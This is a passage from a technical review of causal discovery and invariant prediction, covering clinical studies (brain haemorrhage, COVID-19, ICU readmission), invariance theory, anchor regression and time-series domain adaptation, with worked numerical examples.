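Clinical researchers have often used causal discovery to understand an illness, without building a predictive model. *Causal Structure of Brain Physiology after Brain Injury from Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (Claassen, Rahman and colleagues, 2016) studied 98 comatose patients with bleeding around the brain. Monitors recorded pressure inside the skull, brain oxygen, brain temperature, and signs such as heart rate and breathing. The patients had different problems and treatments, so the researchers inferred a separate causal model for each patient.

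They averaged the readings by the minute, then tested each variable as a possible cause of every other, over five-minute windows up to an hour later, instead of choosing causes in advance. They sorted the values of each possible cause into normal and abnormal ranges and estimated how much it changed the effect on average, with other potential causes held fixed. They kept links with a p-value below 0.05 in the patient's model.

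Most links appeared in only some patients, and some had opposite effects in different people. These differences could be real, since brain injuries disrupt the body's normal control systems. But when the researchers compared patients by severity, age and outcome, they found no group that shared a pattern of links.

Chance may explain some of the variation. The researchers did not correct for multiple tests, arguing that their method computes the measure only for causes that seem to make an effect more likely. But an hour contains twelve five-minute windows, and twelve independent tests at the 5% level would give an unrelated pair a 46% chance of at least one false link. The real figure would be lower if fewer windows qualified or if their results were correlated, but without a correction it is hard to tell an unusual patient from a false positive.

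Claassen and colleagues found that many of the links fit known physiology, such as those from blood pressure to pressure inside the skull and between breathing rate and exhaled carbon dioxide. An expected link from oxygen in the blood to oxygen in the brain was missing, probably because blood oxygen hardly varied. Intensive care staff try to keep it steady, which hides its effects just as a controller hides the effects of a tank's level by holding it constant.

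Other links came from how the variables were calculated or measured. The researchers had calculated one pressure by subtracting another from the blood pressure, so links among the three were expected. Brain temperature also appeared to affect blood flow and water content in the brain, but a single heat-based probe measured all of them. A clinician who read the link between temperature and water content as causal might try to reduce swelling by changing the temperature, but the link may only reflect how the probe works.

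The researchers compared the links with physiology after they had the results, which is a weak test because experts can often explain a link in either direction. A stronger test would be to list beforehand the links that must exist and those that cannot, then count the errors on both lists. The study's most interesting result was a new hypothesis about swelling. In the first days it seemed to depend on fluid levels, and later on oxygen as well. The researchers did not test this in a trial or measure whether the models improved predictions, so the possible gain is only in explanation.

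### Stable links in COVID-19 records

Repeating an analysis on different subsets of patients can remove links that depend on a few unusual cases. Abdollahi, Rezaei Ghahroodi and Mansourian (2026), in *Causal discovery and inference in COVID-19*, did this with records of 1,937 patients from a hospital in Isfahan, Iran. The records covered symptoms, laboratory tests and treatments in hospital, and follow-up 1, 4 and 12 weeks after discharge.

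Their method, Causal Inference over Mixtures (CIM), uses conditional independence tests and allows the causal structure to vary between patients and over time. It also allows for hidden common causes and for selection, such as when the data include only people ill enough for hospital. The original version worked only with continuous variables. Abdollahi and colleagues added tests that can also handle yes-or-no variables such as symptoms. In their simulations, CIM recovered graphs more accurately than four other methods, including the PC algorithm.

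They ran the search 50 times, each time on a random 90% of the patients, and kept links that appeared in at least 80% of the runs. These included a link from cough at admission to cough a week later, and one from existing respiratory disease to breathlessness at admission. Both are plausible, but a doctor would already expect them.

The graph also linked the antibiotic ceftriaxone to death and the blood thinner heparin to admission to intensive care. Both links were two-headed arrows rather than arrows from treatment to outcome, which means a hidden common cause may explain them. Abdollahi and colleagues attribute such links to the severity of the illness and doctors' decisions about whom to treat.

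This is an advantage over a learned graph, which would show only a strong link between ceftriaxone and death. A reader could easily take that link as a warning about the drug. The two-headed arrow gives a reason not to, although it can't show whether ceftriaxone helped.

The stability filter cannot detect confounding. Any two of the random subsets share about 90% of their patients, and sicker patients received more treatment in all of them. A link caused by illness severity will therefore appear in run after run, like the ones for ceftriaxone and heparin. CGT's filter has the same limit, because resampling a plant's data cannot supply measurements from a missing sensor.

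The researchers call their findings hypothesis-generating and did not check them in another hospital. Their graph describes links among symptoms and treatments, but it was not part of a model for predicting which patients would get worse. Predictive accuracy was not the aim of this study or the haemorrhage study.

### Predicting readmission to intensive care

Remoundou, Koumantakis and Roussaki (2026) tested accuracy directly in *Mitigating Clinical Confounding in AI Models*. They used records of 53,639 intensive care patients from a Boston hospital, 11.5% of whom returned to intensive care within 30 days. They trained two ordinary models, XGBoost and an LSTM, to predict who would return. XGBoost combines many decision trees. An LSTM is a neural network designed for sequences, but here it received only the last laboratory values before discharge.

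To make the models causal, the researchers added a single input. They used a causal forest, a method that estimates how the effect of a treatment differs between people, to estimate how each patient's length of stay affected the risk of readmission. They then gave this estimate to both models along with the original data. The "causal-fused" models can still use every correlation that the ordinary ones could. The results were:

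| Measure | XGBoost | XGBoost with causal input | LSTM | LSTM with causal input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.6517 | 0.6909 | 0.7342 | 0.7357 |
| AUPRC | 0.2039 | 0.2706 | 0.3255 | 0.3280 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.1947 | 0.2445 | 0.1996 | 0.1936 |

The causal input raised the AUPRC of the LSTM, the better model, by only 0.0025 and its AUROC by 0.0015. With about 1,230 readmitted patients in the test set, the AUROC has a standard error of about 0.008. A paired comparison would be more precise, because both versions were tested on the same patients, but Remoundou and colleagues report no margin of error. The safest reading is that the causal input neither helped nor harmed the LSTM's accuracy.

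XGBoost seems to have improved more, but its results are inconsistent. The table of scores shows the share of readmissions it caught rising from 41% to 47%, but the counts of correct and incorrect predictions imply that it fell to 30%. Both can be true only if the researchers used different cutoffs for the two sets of results. Even the improved XGBoost was less accurate than the LSTM without a causal input.

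The causal forest also learned from readmissions. For a fair comparison, its training data must exclude the test patients' outcomes, but the researchers do not state whether they excluded them. If they did not, some of XGBoost's gain could come from leakage of those outcomes.

None of the four models gave usable probabilities. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for readmission, 0 otherwise), so lower is better. Predicting the average risk of 11.5% for every patient would score about 0.10, roughly half the models' scores. A doctor could use the models to rank patients by risk, but not to tell a patient their chance of readmission.

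### Does the causal input explain readmissions?

Remoundou and colleagues emphasize explanation more than accuracy. The ordinary XGBoost model relied most on the number of medications, which reflects how frail a patient is but which a doctor can't simply reduce. When given the estimated effect of length of stay as a new input, XGBoost relied on that most. A hospital can change length of stay. The LSTM still relied most on the number of medications, but the new input was among its top five inputs.

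The researchers estimate that a longer stay reduces the risk of readmission by 3.8 percentage points on average. In the raw data, readmitted patients had stayed longer, presumably because they were sicker. If the estimate is right, it corrects a misleading correlation much like the one between vasopressors and low blood pressure.

The study's own graph gives a reason to doubt the estimate. The researchers built the graph with Fast Causal Inference (FCI), a relative of the PC algorithm that allows for hidden common causes. FCI indicated such causes behind the links between readmission and many of the variables, including length of stay. But a causal forest gives the right effect only if the recorded variables account for the common causes of length of stay and readmission.

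The choice of patients could also distort the estimated effect. The researchers excluded everyone who died in hospital or within 30 days, so the estimate applies only to survivors, and survival may depend on when patients leave intensive care. They did not compare the estimate with a trial of later discharge, and they describe it as a hypothesis that should not direct treatment.

A model that uses this estimated effect as an input is not necessarily easier to interpret. A doctor can check the number of medications against the patient's chart, but has no record for checking the estimated effect, which comes from another complex model. The effect's high importance describes what XGBoost computes, so it is relevant to explanation fidelity, but it does not show that keeping a patient longer would prevent a readmission.

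### How often do medical researchers check their graphs?

Studies in this field often do little to check their results. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery in Observational Medical Research*, reviewed 72 studies published up to May 2025, 11 of which used time-series methods. Their table of how each study validated its results lists no validation for 50 of the 72 (69%).

Ten studies asked experts to review the graph, seven checked whether it stayed stable when the data changed, and six used further statistical tests. Some did more than one of these. Only four, or about 6%, used an independent data set. Even an independent data set would not expose a confounder present in both data sets, such as doctors everywhere giving stronger drugs to sicker patients.

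The table has no category for experiments in which someone changed a supposed cause and measured the effect. Some researchers may have had trial results in mind when they judged a graph, but the review did not count these cases separately. It also left out studies based only on experimental data, and it did not search the main computer science databases, so the shares may differ for work indexed there.

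In one of the studies in the review, Gururaghavendran and Murray compared several causal discovery methods on data about deaths from heart disease. They checked the results against the fact that a placebo should have no effect. Any method that draws an arrow from the placebo to survival has made a mistake, and researchers can see this without running a new trial. The methods did better with guidance from experts and prior knowledge.

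Hospitals and plants have similar variables with known effects, such as the serial number of a monitor or a gauge that isn't connected to anything. Adding a few of them before the search would give a rough false-alarm rate for that record. This test would not reveal every confounded link, because a serial number has no connection to how ill a patient is. The placebo is a better model for confounded links because patients who reliably take their pills may differ from those who don't, so a method has to separate the effect of the pill from those differences.

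Few of these graphs have been used where a mistake would affect a patient. Liu and colleagues found that only one of the 72 studies aimed to support clinical decisions, while 28 looked for the causes of disease. A graph with some wrong arrows can still help a researcher choose what to investigate next, if an experiment follows.

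## Why would a causal model be expected to transfer to a new site?

The fault-detection and readmission scores described so far come from the same plants, servers and hospital that supplied the training data. The argument that a causal model will also work at a new site is mathematical and depends on conditions the site may not meet.

### The invariance argument

In a structural causal model, each equation describes a separate mechanism, so changing one equation leaves the others as they were. Suppose a second plant has different pump schedules and gauges, but the same process produces the target Y. Then Y depends on its direct causes in the same way at both plants. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, write this condition as

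Y = g(direct causes, noise),

where the function g and the distribution of the noise are the same in every domain, and the noise is independent of the direct causes. Everything else may differ. Statisticians call a relation that stays the same in every domain invariant. The relation between Y and one of its effects has no such protection, because it also depends on the mechanism that produces the effect, and the new site may have a different one.

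For example, suppose a plant heats a product. C is the heating power, Y is the product's temperature, which only a laboratory sample reveals, and E is the reading of a sensor on the vessel's wall. All three are deviations from their usual values, and

Y = C + noise with variance 1

E = Y + noise with variance 0.25.

An engineer who predicts Y from C alone has a mean squared error of 1, the variance of the first noise term. Adding the sensor reading, E, reduces the error to 0.2. The sensor's noise has a quarter of the variance that C leaves unexplained, so the best prediction, 0.2 × C + 0.8 × E, gives E four times the weight of C.

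If the sensor at the second plant reads d degrees too high, this prediction is too high by 0.8d and its error is 0.2 + 0.64d². The causal model, with its constant error of 1, does better only when d exceeds about 1.12. Other changes have different effects:

| Change at the second plant | Error using C alone | Error using C and E |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| More heating power | 1.00 | 0.20 |
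| Sensor reads 1 degree too high | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Sensor reads 3 degrees too high | 1.00 | 5.96 |
| Variance of the sensor noise rises from 0.25 to 1.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Better insulation makes the product 2 degrees hotter | 5.00 | 0.36 |

Not every difference between the plants favours the causal model. More heating power changes all three variables but leaves both formulas correct. Better insulation changes the mechanism that produces Y, which makes the causal model's error five times as large. The heating power does not reflect this change, but the sensor detects most of it.

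Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026) point out in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* that, even with an unchanged mechanism, the causal model's error is exactly constant only if the noise adds to the effect of the causes and is independent of them. If the temperature fluctuated more at high power, the model would make larger errors at a plant that used more power, but the formula would still be the best way to predict Y from C.

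### The minimax result

Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, turn the argument into a theorem about the worst case. For each predictor f, take the largest value of

E[(Y − f(X))²]

over all possible sites, where X contains every recorded variable. If Y has the same relation to its direct causes at every site, no predictor has a smaller worst-case error than the causal one. Such a predictor is called minimax because it minimises the maximum error.

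The proof uses one of the possible sites, where a broken wall sensor gives readings unrelated to Y. No model predicts better at that site than the causal model, whose error is 1, so every other model has a worst-case error of at least 1. The causal model's error is 1 at every site, so no other model has a lower worst-case error.

The theorem needs several conditions:

1. The record includes all the direct causes, or at least some set of predictors with an invariant relation to Y.
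2. This relation also holds at the new site. Nobody can test this with data from the old sites. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues call it a strong assumption, but doubt that anything useful can be proved about an unseen site without one like it.
3. The formula is still correct if the causes take values outside their old range. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, show that this requires strong assumptions about the shape of the relation, such as that it continues in a straight line.
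4. The other variables can change without limit.

The fourth condition often makes the causal model too conservative. Suppose the engineers know that no sensor is off by more than 1 degree. Giving E a weight of 1/(1.25 + 1²) = 0.44 and C the rest then minimizes the worst-case error. That error is 0.56, compared with 0.84 for the original formula and 1 for the causal model. A larger limit on the offset lowers the weight of E but never makes it zero. Anchor regression applies the same idea to linear models with bounded shifts.

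The compromise fails if the engineers are wrong about the limit. With an offset of 3 degrees, its error is 2.14, more than twice the causal model's. Christiansen and colleagues prove that, in general, a predictor that is optimal for one set of shifts can fail this way when the real shift lies outside that set.

A causal model therefore protects against large shifts but has a larger error at ordinary sites. Suppose there are ten plants, and the sensor reads 3 degrees too high at one of them and correctly at the other nine. The formula with both inputs has a lower average error than the causal model (0.78 versus 1), but its error at the plant with the faulty sensor is 5.96. The causal model may be the better choice if one bad prediction could ruin a batch or harm a patient.

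The causal model can also predict better on average if the sites differ enough. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove this for an effect of Y whose slope varies around zero, so that the effect rises with Y at some sites and falls at others.

### Keeping the effects that do not change

If both plants use the same sensor with the same calibration, leaving out its readings wastes information. Kühne and colleagues study a set of predictors called the stable blanket. It keeps as much information about Y as possible but excludes any effect of Y whose mechanism may change, along with everything downstream of that effect. They prove that predictions from the stable blanket are never worse on average than predictions from the direct causes alone, whichever of the allowed changes occurs.

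In their example, a car insurer predicts claims from a car's safety features and colour. Both correlate with claims, but only the safety features affect them. A customer who learns how the insurer sets its prices can choose another colour and pay less without becoming a safer driver. The model causes this shift, and the insurer can anticipate which variables customers will change.

A hospital rarely knows precisely what will differ at another site. Using every stable predictor is also not always best. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) shows that a subset of them can be more robust in the worst case, because the variables left out may change in ways that make the full set a poor choice.

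### When the record omits a direct cause

In the example of one pump feeding two pipes, suppose an engineer wants to forecast the second pipe's sensor reading but has no record of the pump. The reading then has no recorded cause, so a strictly causal model can only forecast the average reading, with an error of 1. Using the first pipe's sensor as a proxy for the pump reduces the error to 0.59.

Which model predicts better at a new plant depends on what has changed. If the first sensor reads d units too high, the proxy model's error is 0.59 + 0.41d², which exceeds 1 when d is greater than 1. If the average pump setting is 2 units higher instead, the causal model's error rises to 3.56 and the proxy model's only to 0.92, even though the pump and pipes work exactly as before.

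*Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (Zuo and Wang, 2026) shows that this problem is general. When some of the target's causes are not recorded, its relation to the recorded causes depends partly on how the recorded and missing causes vary together, which can differ between sites. In hospitals, the missing cause may be treatment, as it was for the pneumonia patients with asthma.

Zuo and Wang propose choosing the predictors separately for each new site, using only its unlabelled data (records without the outcome). These data can show signs that a predictor has changed. A noisier proxy, for instance, has a larger variance and correlates less with other variables. Their method learns from earlier sites which signs mean that the proxy has become unreliable. It can't work when two different changes leave the same signs. In the pump example, a higher average on the first sensor could mean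 a faster pump or a badly calibrated gauge, and these call for opposite choices.

### Invariant causal prediction

If direct causes have an invariant relation to the target, a search for invariant relations may reveal the causes. Invariant causal prediction (ICP), which Peters and colleagues introduced, does this with data from several domains:

1. For every possible set of predictors, including the empty set, fit a regression of the target on that set.
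2. Test whether the regression holds equally well in every domain, for example by comparing the mean and variance of its residuals. Reject the set if they differ.
3. Report only the predictors that appear in all the remaining sets.

With tests at the 5% level, there is at least a 95% probability that the result contains only direct causes. This is because the true set of causes is one of the sets that ICP tests, and unless the test wrongly rejects it, step 3 removes every predictor outside it. The guarantee does not require the faithfulness assumption or knowledge of which variables changed between domains, but it does assume that nothing changed the target's own mechanism.

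In the heating example, suppose two plants differ in both their average heating power and the offset of their wall sensors. The empty set fails because the product's average temperature differs between the plants. The sets {E} and {C, E} fail because the sensor offset changes the average residual, unless the effects cancel exactly. Only {C} passes, so ICP correctly identifies the heating power as the cause.

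If the plants differ only in the sensor offset, the temperature has the same distribution at both, so the empty set also passes. No predictor then appears in every set that passes, and ICP returns no causes. The same happens with data from a single plant. If the target's mechanism differs between the plants, ICP should reject every set, given enough data, and again return no causes.

Such caution suits a scientist who wants to avoid false causes, but it can produce a poor predictor. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust et al., 2026) gives an example in which the target has two direct causes, and only the first varies between the old sites. ICP correctly reports the first cause but misses the second. If the second cause is higher by t at the new site, a model that uses only the first has an error of 2 + t².

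Rojas-Carulla and colleagues therefore choose, from the predictor sets that pass the tests, the one with the lowest error on held-out data, even if it includes effects of the target. When all the old sites are identical, their method uses every predictor, whereas ICP uses none. But a set that passes at the old sites may fail at the new one, and the old data can't show which sets will.

The search also takes a lot of computation. With 50 possible predictors, there are about 10¹⁵ sets to test. A faster algorithm is unlikely to remove the problem, since *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) cites a proof that finding exactly invariant sets is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues suggest searching greedily or selecting a few promising predictors first. Tests on small samples may also fail to reject unstable sets, a loss of power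 that *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) also notes.

For time series, *Invariant Causal Prediction for Sequential Data* (Pfister, Bühlmann and Peters, 2017) uses changes over time in place of separate sites. The method adds past values to each regression and tests whether the coefficients and residual variance stay the same throughout the record. Unlike a Granger test, it can identify causes that act within a single time step. It requires other variables to change while the target's mechanism stays the same. The helium cooling plant in Sweden might meet this condition because operators changed the settings between recording periods, but a plant in steady operation would not.

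*Model-based causal feature selection for general response types* (Kook, Saengkyongam and colleagues, 2023) extends ICP to yes-or-no outcomes, counts and survival times, which are common in clinical data. In its simulated yes-or-no example, a model that uses both a cause and an effect of the outcome predicts more accurately than one that uses only the cause, but only the cause-only model is stable across the two domains.

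### A few labelled cases from the new site

A hospital that adopts a model can often collect some labelled cases of its own, from patients whose outcomes it knows. Kostin and colleagues study how much causal knowledge helps in that case. They assume plentiful data from the old sites, n labelled cases from the new one, and a list of candidate models, each using a different set of predictors that might be invariant.

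The answer depends on how much the candidates' errors differ at the new site. For linear models with bounded data, Kostin and colleagues prove that the new cases are enough to exploit a good candidate when its error is lower than the others' by more than about

log(number of candidates) / n.

Their procedure has three steps:

1. Train every candidate on the old data, and split the new cases into two halves.
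2. Fit a local model to the first half, and discard candidates whose predictions differ too much from it. If none remain, use the local model.
3. On the second half, combine the remaining candidates into a weighted average, discard those too far from it, and repeat until the list stops shrinking.

The second step protects the hospital from a model that does worse than one trained only on its own patients. The third makes better use of the cases than simply choosing the candidate with the lowest error on them. When the number of cases, n, is large, that simpler method generally needs a much larger gap in error between candidates, about √(log(number of candidates)/n). To distinguish gaps a tenth the size, it needs about 100 times as many cases, while the new procedure needs about 10 times as many.

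Kostin and colleagues also prove that, with two candidates, no algorithm can reliably exploit the better one if n is below a constant divided by the gap, even with unlimited data from the old sites. It is still unknown whether the logarithm is necessary for longer lists.

In the heating example, the two candidate models have errors of 1 and 0.2 + 0.64d², where d is the sensor offset. The gap between the errors is 0.8 with no offset but only 0.03 with an offset of 1.1, so choosing between the models takes about 30 times as many laboratory samples in the second case. But choosing the wrong model in that case adds only 0.03 to the error. When two models' errors are so close that the data can't show which is better, choosing the wrong one adds little error.

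The theorem still requires a minimum number of new cases, which grows slightly faster than the number of variables. But this minimum does not rise with the accuracy the hospital wants, provided a good candidate exists and the others are clearly worse. A model trained only on local patients would need ten times as many cases to get ten times closer to the best possible error.

In a simulation by Kostin and colleagues, causal knowledge helped most when the shift at the new site was medium-sized and few new cases were available. The simulation has two causes of a disease and two symptoms, one of which changes at the new site. With full causal knowledge, there are two candidate sets of variables for the model: the best invariant set and the set of all four variables. Tests at the old sites leave eight candidates, and without causal knowledge there are 16. All three lists of candidates gave similar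 results when the shift was small, because the model with all four variables was then the best, and when it was large, because even four or eight new cases were enough to identify the unstable models. With four cases and a medium shift, the longer lists generally led to larger errors.

The guarantee holds for any list of candidate models, even one that didn't come from a causal graph. So a discovered graph with some wrong arrows can still be useful at a new hospital if at least one of the models it suggests works there, because the hospital's own cases can rule out the others.

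## Do causal models transfer better when they are tested at new sites?

In theory, a model that uses only the target's direct causes is the safest choice when everything else may change a lot. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, found no such advantage in any of the 16 prediction tasks they tested, which came from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Anchor regression, which keeps all the inputs but discourages relations that differ between sites, has done somewhat better in intensive care.

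### Sixteen tasks with causes chosen by experts

Each task has data from several domains, so researchers can train a model in one and test it in another. Nastl and Hardt chose the causes by hand, using published research, government sources and advice from a medical practitioner. They called a feature (an input variable) causal only if it almost certainly affects the target and it is hard to argue that the target affects it. A larger set, the "arguably causal" features, also includes features whose effect on the target is plausible but uncertain, and features that both affect the target and are affected by it.

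In the diabetes task, for instance, education is causal. Obesity is only arguably causal, because insulin treatment can make people gain weight. High blood pressure is in neither set, because diabetes raises the risk of it. Nastl and Hardt call such effects of the target anti-causal.

Three of the tasks use intensive care data, and the strict definition left very few features in each:

| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
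|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |
| Length of stay in intensive care | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |
| Sepsis | 40 | 39 | 5 |

Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models, from boosted decision trees to neural networks, and compared the best ones for each set of features. In all 16 tasks, the models with every feature were the most accurate in both the training domain and the new one, within the margin of error. Models with the arguably causal features came second, and those with only the causal features came last. In seven tasks, the models with only causal features essentially predicted the most common outcome for everyone.

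In seven tasks, the causal models lost significantly more accuracy in a new domain than the models with all features, so better transfer didn't make up for their lower accuracy. The causal features did better in only one task, hospital mortality, where the model predicted the same outcome for every patient. The accuracy of such a model changes only with the death rate, and a doctor can't use it to tell patients apart.

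A model with five inputs may do badly just because it has too little information, so the 1,445 arguably causal features give a fairer test. They did not improve transfer either. In 15 of the 16 tasks, the loss of accuracy with arguably causal features was indistinguishable from the loss with all features.

In all five tasks that had anti-causal features, adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain. In two of these tasks, models that used only anti-causal features did extremely badly there. A feature that is unreliable alone can therefore still help when combined with others.

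Methods designed to transfer across domains did not change the result. One of them, invariant risk minimization, looks for a representation of the data that supports the same best predictor in every training domain. Nastl and Hardt tested it and four related methods on the eight tasks with enough training domains, and none outperformed ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features.

Causal discovery was even less useful. The PC algorithm returned at least one cause of the target in only four of 14 tasks, Fast Causal Inference in one of 14, and invariant causal prediction in one of six. For unemployment, the PC algorithm selected weeks worked in the past year as a cause, though it is more plausibly a result.

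Nastl and Hardt also drew 500 random sets of features for each task. Almost none significantly outperformed the full set, and the exceptions all came from one task, predicting whether a student answers a question correctly. These sets all lacked the feature that names the skill being tested, such as rounding. The skill clearly affects the answer, so in this task leaving out a cause improved transfer.

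One possible explanation is that the domains contain the same kinds of people in different proportions. The best prediction for each kind would then be the same everywhere, and a model that can distinguish more kinds would do better in every domain.

Some of these tasks do not resemble a move to a new hospital. The domains in the diabetes task are racial groups, and both MIMIC-III tasks (mortality and length of stay) use data from a single hospital in Boston, so they can only test transfer between groups of its patients. A new hospital may also differ in its equipment, record systems and treatment policies.

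### Were the causal features stable?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) reply in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* that the benchmark tasks did not meet the conditions of the theory. They examined Nastl and Hardt's plots of how far each feature's relation to the target shifted between domains, choosing three tasks in which the full set of features had its largest advantage: predicting income, public health insurance and voting.

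Many non-causal features had almost the same relation to the target in both domains, so a model could safely use them. The relation changed most for some features that Nastl and Hardt had labelled causal, including birthplace and race in the income task and age in the insurance task. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the labels are wrong or the relations are distorted by unrecorded common causes.

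They also simulated a case in which the causal model wins, with the equation

y = a × x + s × b × r + noise,

where x is the causal feature, r stands for the non-causal features and s is 1 in the training data. The model with all features predicted better when s stayed at 1, and the model with only x predicted better when s became −1. If there is one r, b is 1, and x, r and the noise are independent with variance 1, the errors are 1 + (1 − s)² with all features and 1 + s² with x alone. The model with only x therefore wins once the other relation has lost more than half its strength.

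However, the equation doesn't suit this argument well, because if it is read as a structural causal model, r causes y, but its effect is unstable. The simulation shows the value of stable inputs, whether or not they are causes.

The reply gives a convincing reason why the causal models did worse, and it is compatible with the conclusion of Nastl and Hardt, who accept the mathematics and question only whether real data meet its assumptions. But the reply does not make causal features a better choice in practice. If experts' causes can be unstable and many other features are stable, knowing which features are causes is little help in predicting which relations will hold at the next site. Checking stability beforehand requires data from several sites, and only half of the 16 tasks had more than one training domain with enough data.

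Both sides expect causal models to do better when the shift is large. Nastl and Hardt suggest testing this by predicting pneumonia deaths outside hospital, where asthma patients would no longer receive intensive care, and by predicting hospital deaths after the hospital changes its record system.

*Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) describes a model that uses only the causes found by a discovery method. After training on patients aged 75 or younger, it predicted accurately for older patients. A second test used patients admitted before 2014 for training and later patients for testing. Neither test used data from a new hospital. The paper also acknowledges that non-causal variables may contain useful extra information and that a direct comparison with models that use them may be unfair. That comparison is the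 relevant one for someone choosing a model, and Nastl and Hardt made it.

### Anchor regression in nine intensive care databases

Anchor regression can be used without deciding which variables are causes. In *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2026) applied it to data from 400,000 patients in nine databases from North America, Europe and China. They expected the effect of vasopressors on blood pressure to be stable across hospitals, but the drugs' correlation with death to change with treatment policy.

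The method chooses the coefficients β that minimise

Σ over sites [ Σ (y − Xβ)² + (γ − 1) × n × (mean residual)² ],

where X contains the inputs, n is the number of observations at the site, and the mean residual is the model's average error there, with its sign. The squared errors at a site add up to n × (variance of the residuals + mean residual²). The formula therefore counts the second part γ times instead of once. With γ = 1 it is ordinary regression, and a very large γ forces the average error at every training site towards zero.

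The earlier heating example shows what this does. Heating power C determines a product's temperature Y, and a wall sensor E measures Y imperfectly. Suppose an engineer has equal amounts of data from two plants, one with a sensor that reads 1 degree too high and one with a sensor that reads 1 degree too low. Anchor regression then gives E a weight of 1/(1.25 + γ) and C the rest. The mean squared errors at a third plant would be:

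| γ | Weight of the sensor | Sensor correct | Sensor off by 1 degree | Sensor off by 3 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 2.14 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Very large | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With γ = 9, the formula has the lowest possible worst-case error for offsets of up to 3 degrees, which is √9 times the offset in the training data.

Londschien and colleagues also developed anchor boosting, which applies the same penalty to boosted decision trees and allows nonlinear relations. The guarantee for linear models does not apply to the trees. However, a tree predicts a constant value outside the range of its training data, so its predictions can't become extreme at an unusual hospital.

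They tested the models on databases not used in training. One task was to forecast a patient's creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, 24 hours ahead. Anchor boosting with γ above 1 lowered the squared error by about 1% on four databases. On PICdb, from a children's hospital in China, it lowered the error by about 3%, although five of the six training databases contained only adults. Linear anchor regression lowered the error by 1 to 3% on three databases, including PICdb.

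Anchor boosting raised the AUPRC for predicting acute kidney injury within 48 hours by about 1% on some databases and 4% on PICdb. The penalty also improved forecasts of lactate and circulatory failure on some databases, but not all.

None of this involves a causal graph. Anchor regression relaxes the assumptions a causal estimate needs, and Londschien and colleagues note that it gives up causal inference in exchange for robustness. Its coefficients are not treatment effects, so a doctor could not use them to choose a vasopressor dose. The gains support the idea that stable relations transfer better, but not the claim that discovering a causal graph is the way to find them.

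### How many local patients is a 1% gain worth?

A 1% fall in squared error is small compared with the differences in error between databases. To gauge its practical value, Londschien and colleagues trained separate models on growing samples of patients from the target database, starting with 25, and recorded how many patients it took to match a model trained only on the other databases.

Measured by the number of local patients needed to match a model, the best gains were substantial. On MIMIC-III, matching anchor boosting took roughly twice as many local patients as matching boosting without the anchor penalty. Linear anchor regression had a similar advantage on three databases, including the large American collection eICU, where its gain in squared error had looked minor.

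The children's hospital showed the opposite pattern. Its 3% improvement in squared error was the largest, but a model trained on fewer than 100 local patients matched even the imported model trained with the penalty. A hospital that could collect that many records would do as well training its own model.

A hospital can't count on these gains, because it has to choose γ before it knows how well the model will work there. Londschien and colleagues tried the usual method of leaving out each training database in turn and selecting the γ whose models predict the left-out databases best on average. This typically gave a value between 1 and 4, which they consider reasonable for similar hospitals but too small for the most unusual ones. Choosing γ by the worst result instead of the average is also difficult, because patients in some databases are harder to predict.

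Knowing the size of the shift in advance isn't enough to choose γ either. In the linear models, the best γ depended on the ordinary penalty that keeps coefficients small. Making that penalty ten times stronger reduced the best γ by a factor of about ten. The researchers knew of no existing theory that explains this.

The method also worked when its assumptions failed. The anchor, the variable that defines the sites, should not be affected by what happens to the patient. Londschien and colleagues instead used diagnosis codes as the anchor, which hospitals usually assign at the end of a stay, and still saw improvements. This is convenient for users, but it weakens the link between the gains and the causal theory. This result and the trade-off between the two penalties suggest that part of the benefit may come from constraining the model in general.

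### Aligning the relations between sensors

Anchor regression works on summaries of each patient's recent history, such as averages and trends. Other methods work directly on the time series and train a network to learn the same relations between variables at the old site and the new one. Most of these assume that the new site has sensor readings but no labels, such as records of which boilers failed.

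Sparse associative structure alignment (SASA), which Cai, Chen and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Time Series Domain Adaptation via Sparse Associative Structure Alignment*, follows this plan:

1. For each variable, a network processes recent stretches of different lengths and selects the most informative ones. This allows the same process to start earlier or last longer at another site.
2. It compares each variable's selected stretches with those of the others and sets weak links to exactly zero, which leaves a sparse table of link strengths.
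3. During training, a penalty pushes the average tables of the two sites towards each other, while the network learns to predict the labels from the old site.

Cai and colleagues assumed that causal structure is stable but considered it too complex to learn, so their method, SASA, aligns associations instead. In the example of one pump feeding two pipes, SASA could keep the link between the two flow sensors, because their readings have the same correlation in every plant with that layout.

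They tested SASA on faults in three boilers, air pollution in four Chinese cities, and deaths among intensive care patients in four age groups. The results, averaged over all pairs of domains, were:

| Method | Boiler faults (AUROC) | Patient deaths (AUROC) | Air pollution (error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM without adaptation | 0.812 | 0.758 | 33.8 |
| VRADA, the best competing method | 0.826 | 0.772 | 32.0 |
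| SASA without structure alignment | 0.834 | 0.782 | 30.4 |
| SASA | 0.845 | 0.792 | 29.5 |

Removing the third step, which aligns the link tables, cut SASA's improvement over the LSTM by about a third on boilers, 29% on patient deaths and a fifth on air pollution. The rest of the improvement came from other parts of the design, including how SASA handles differences in timing. Of the three tests, the boiler test is the closest to trying a model at a new plant because each domain is a separate machine, but three boilers allow only six transfers.

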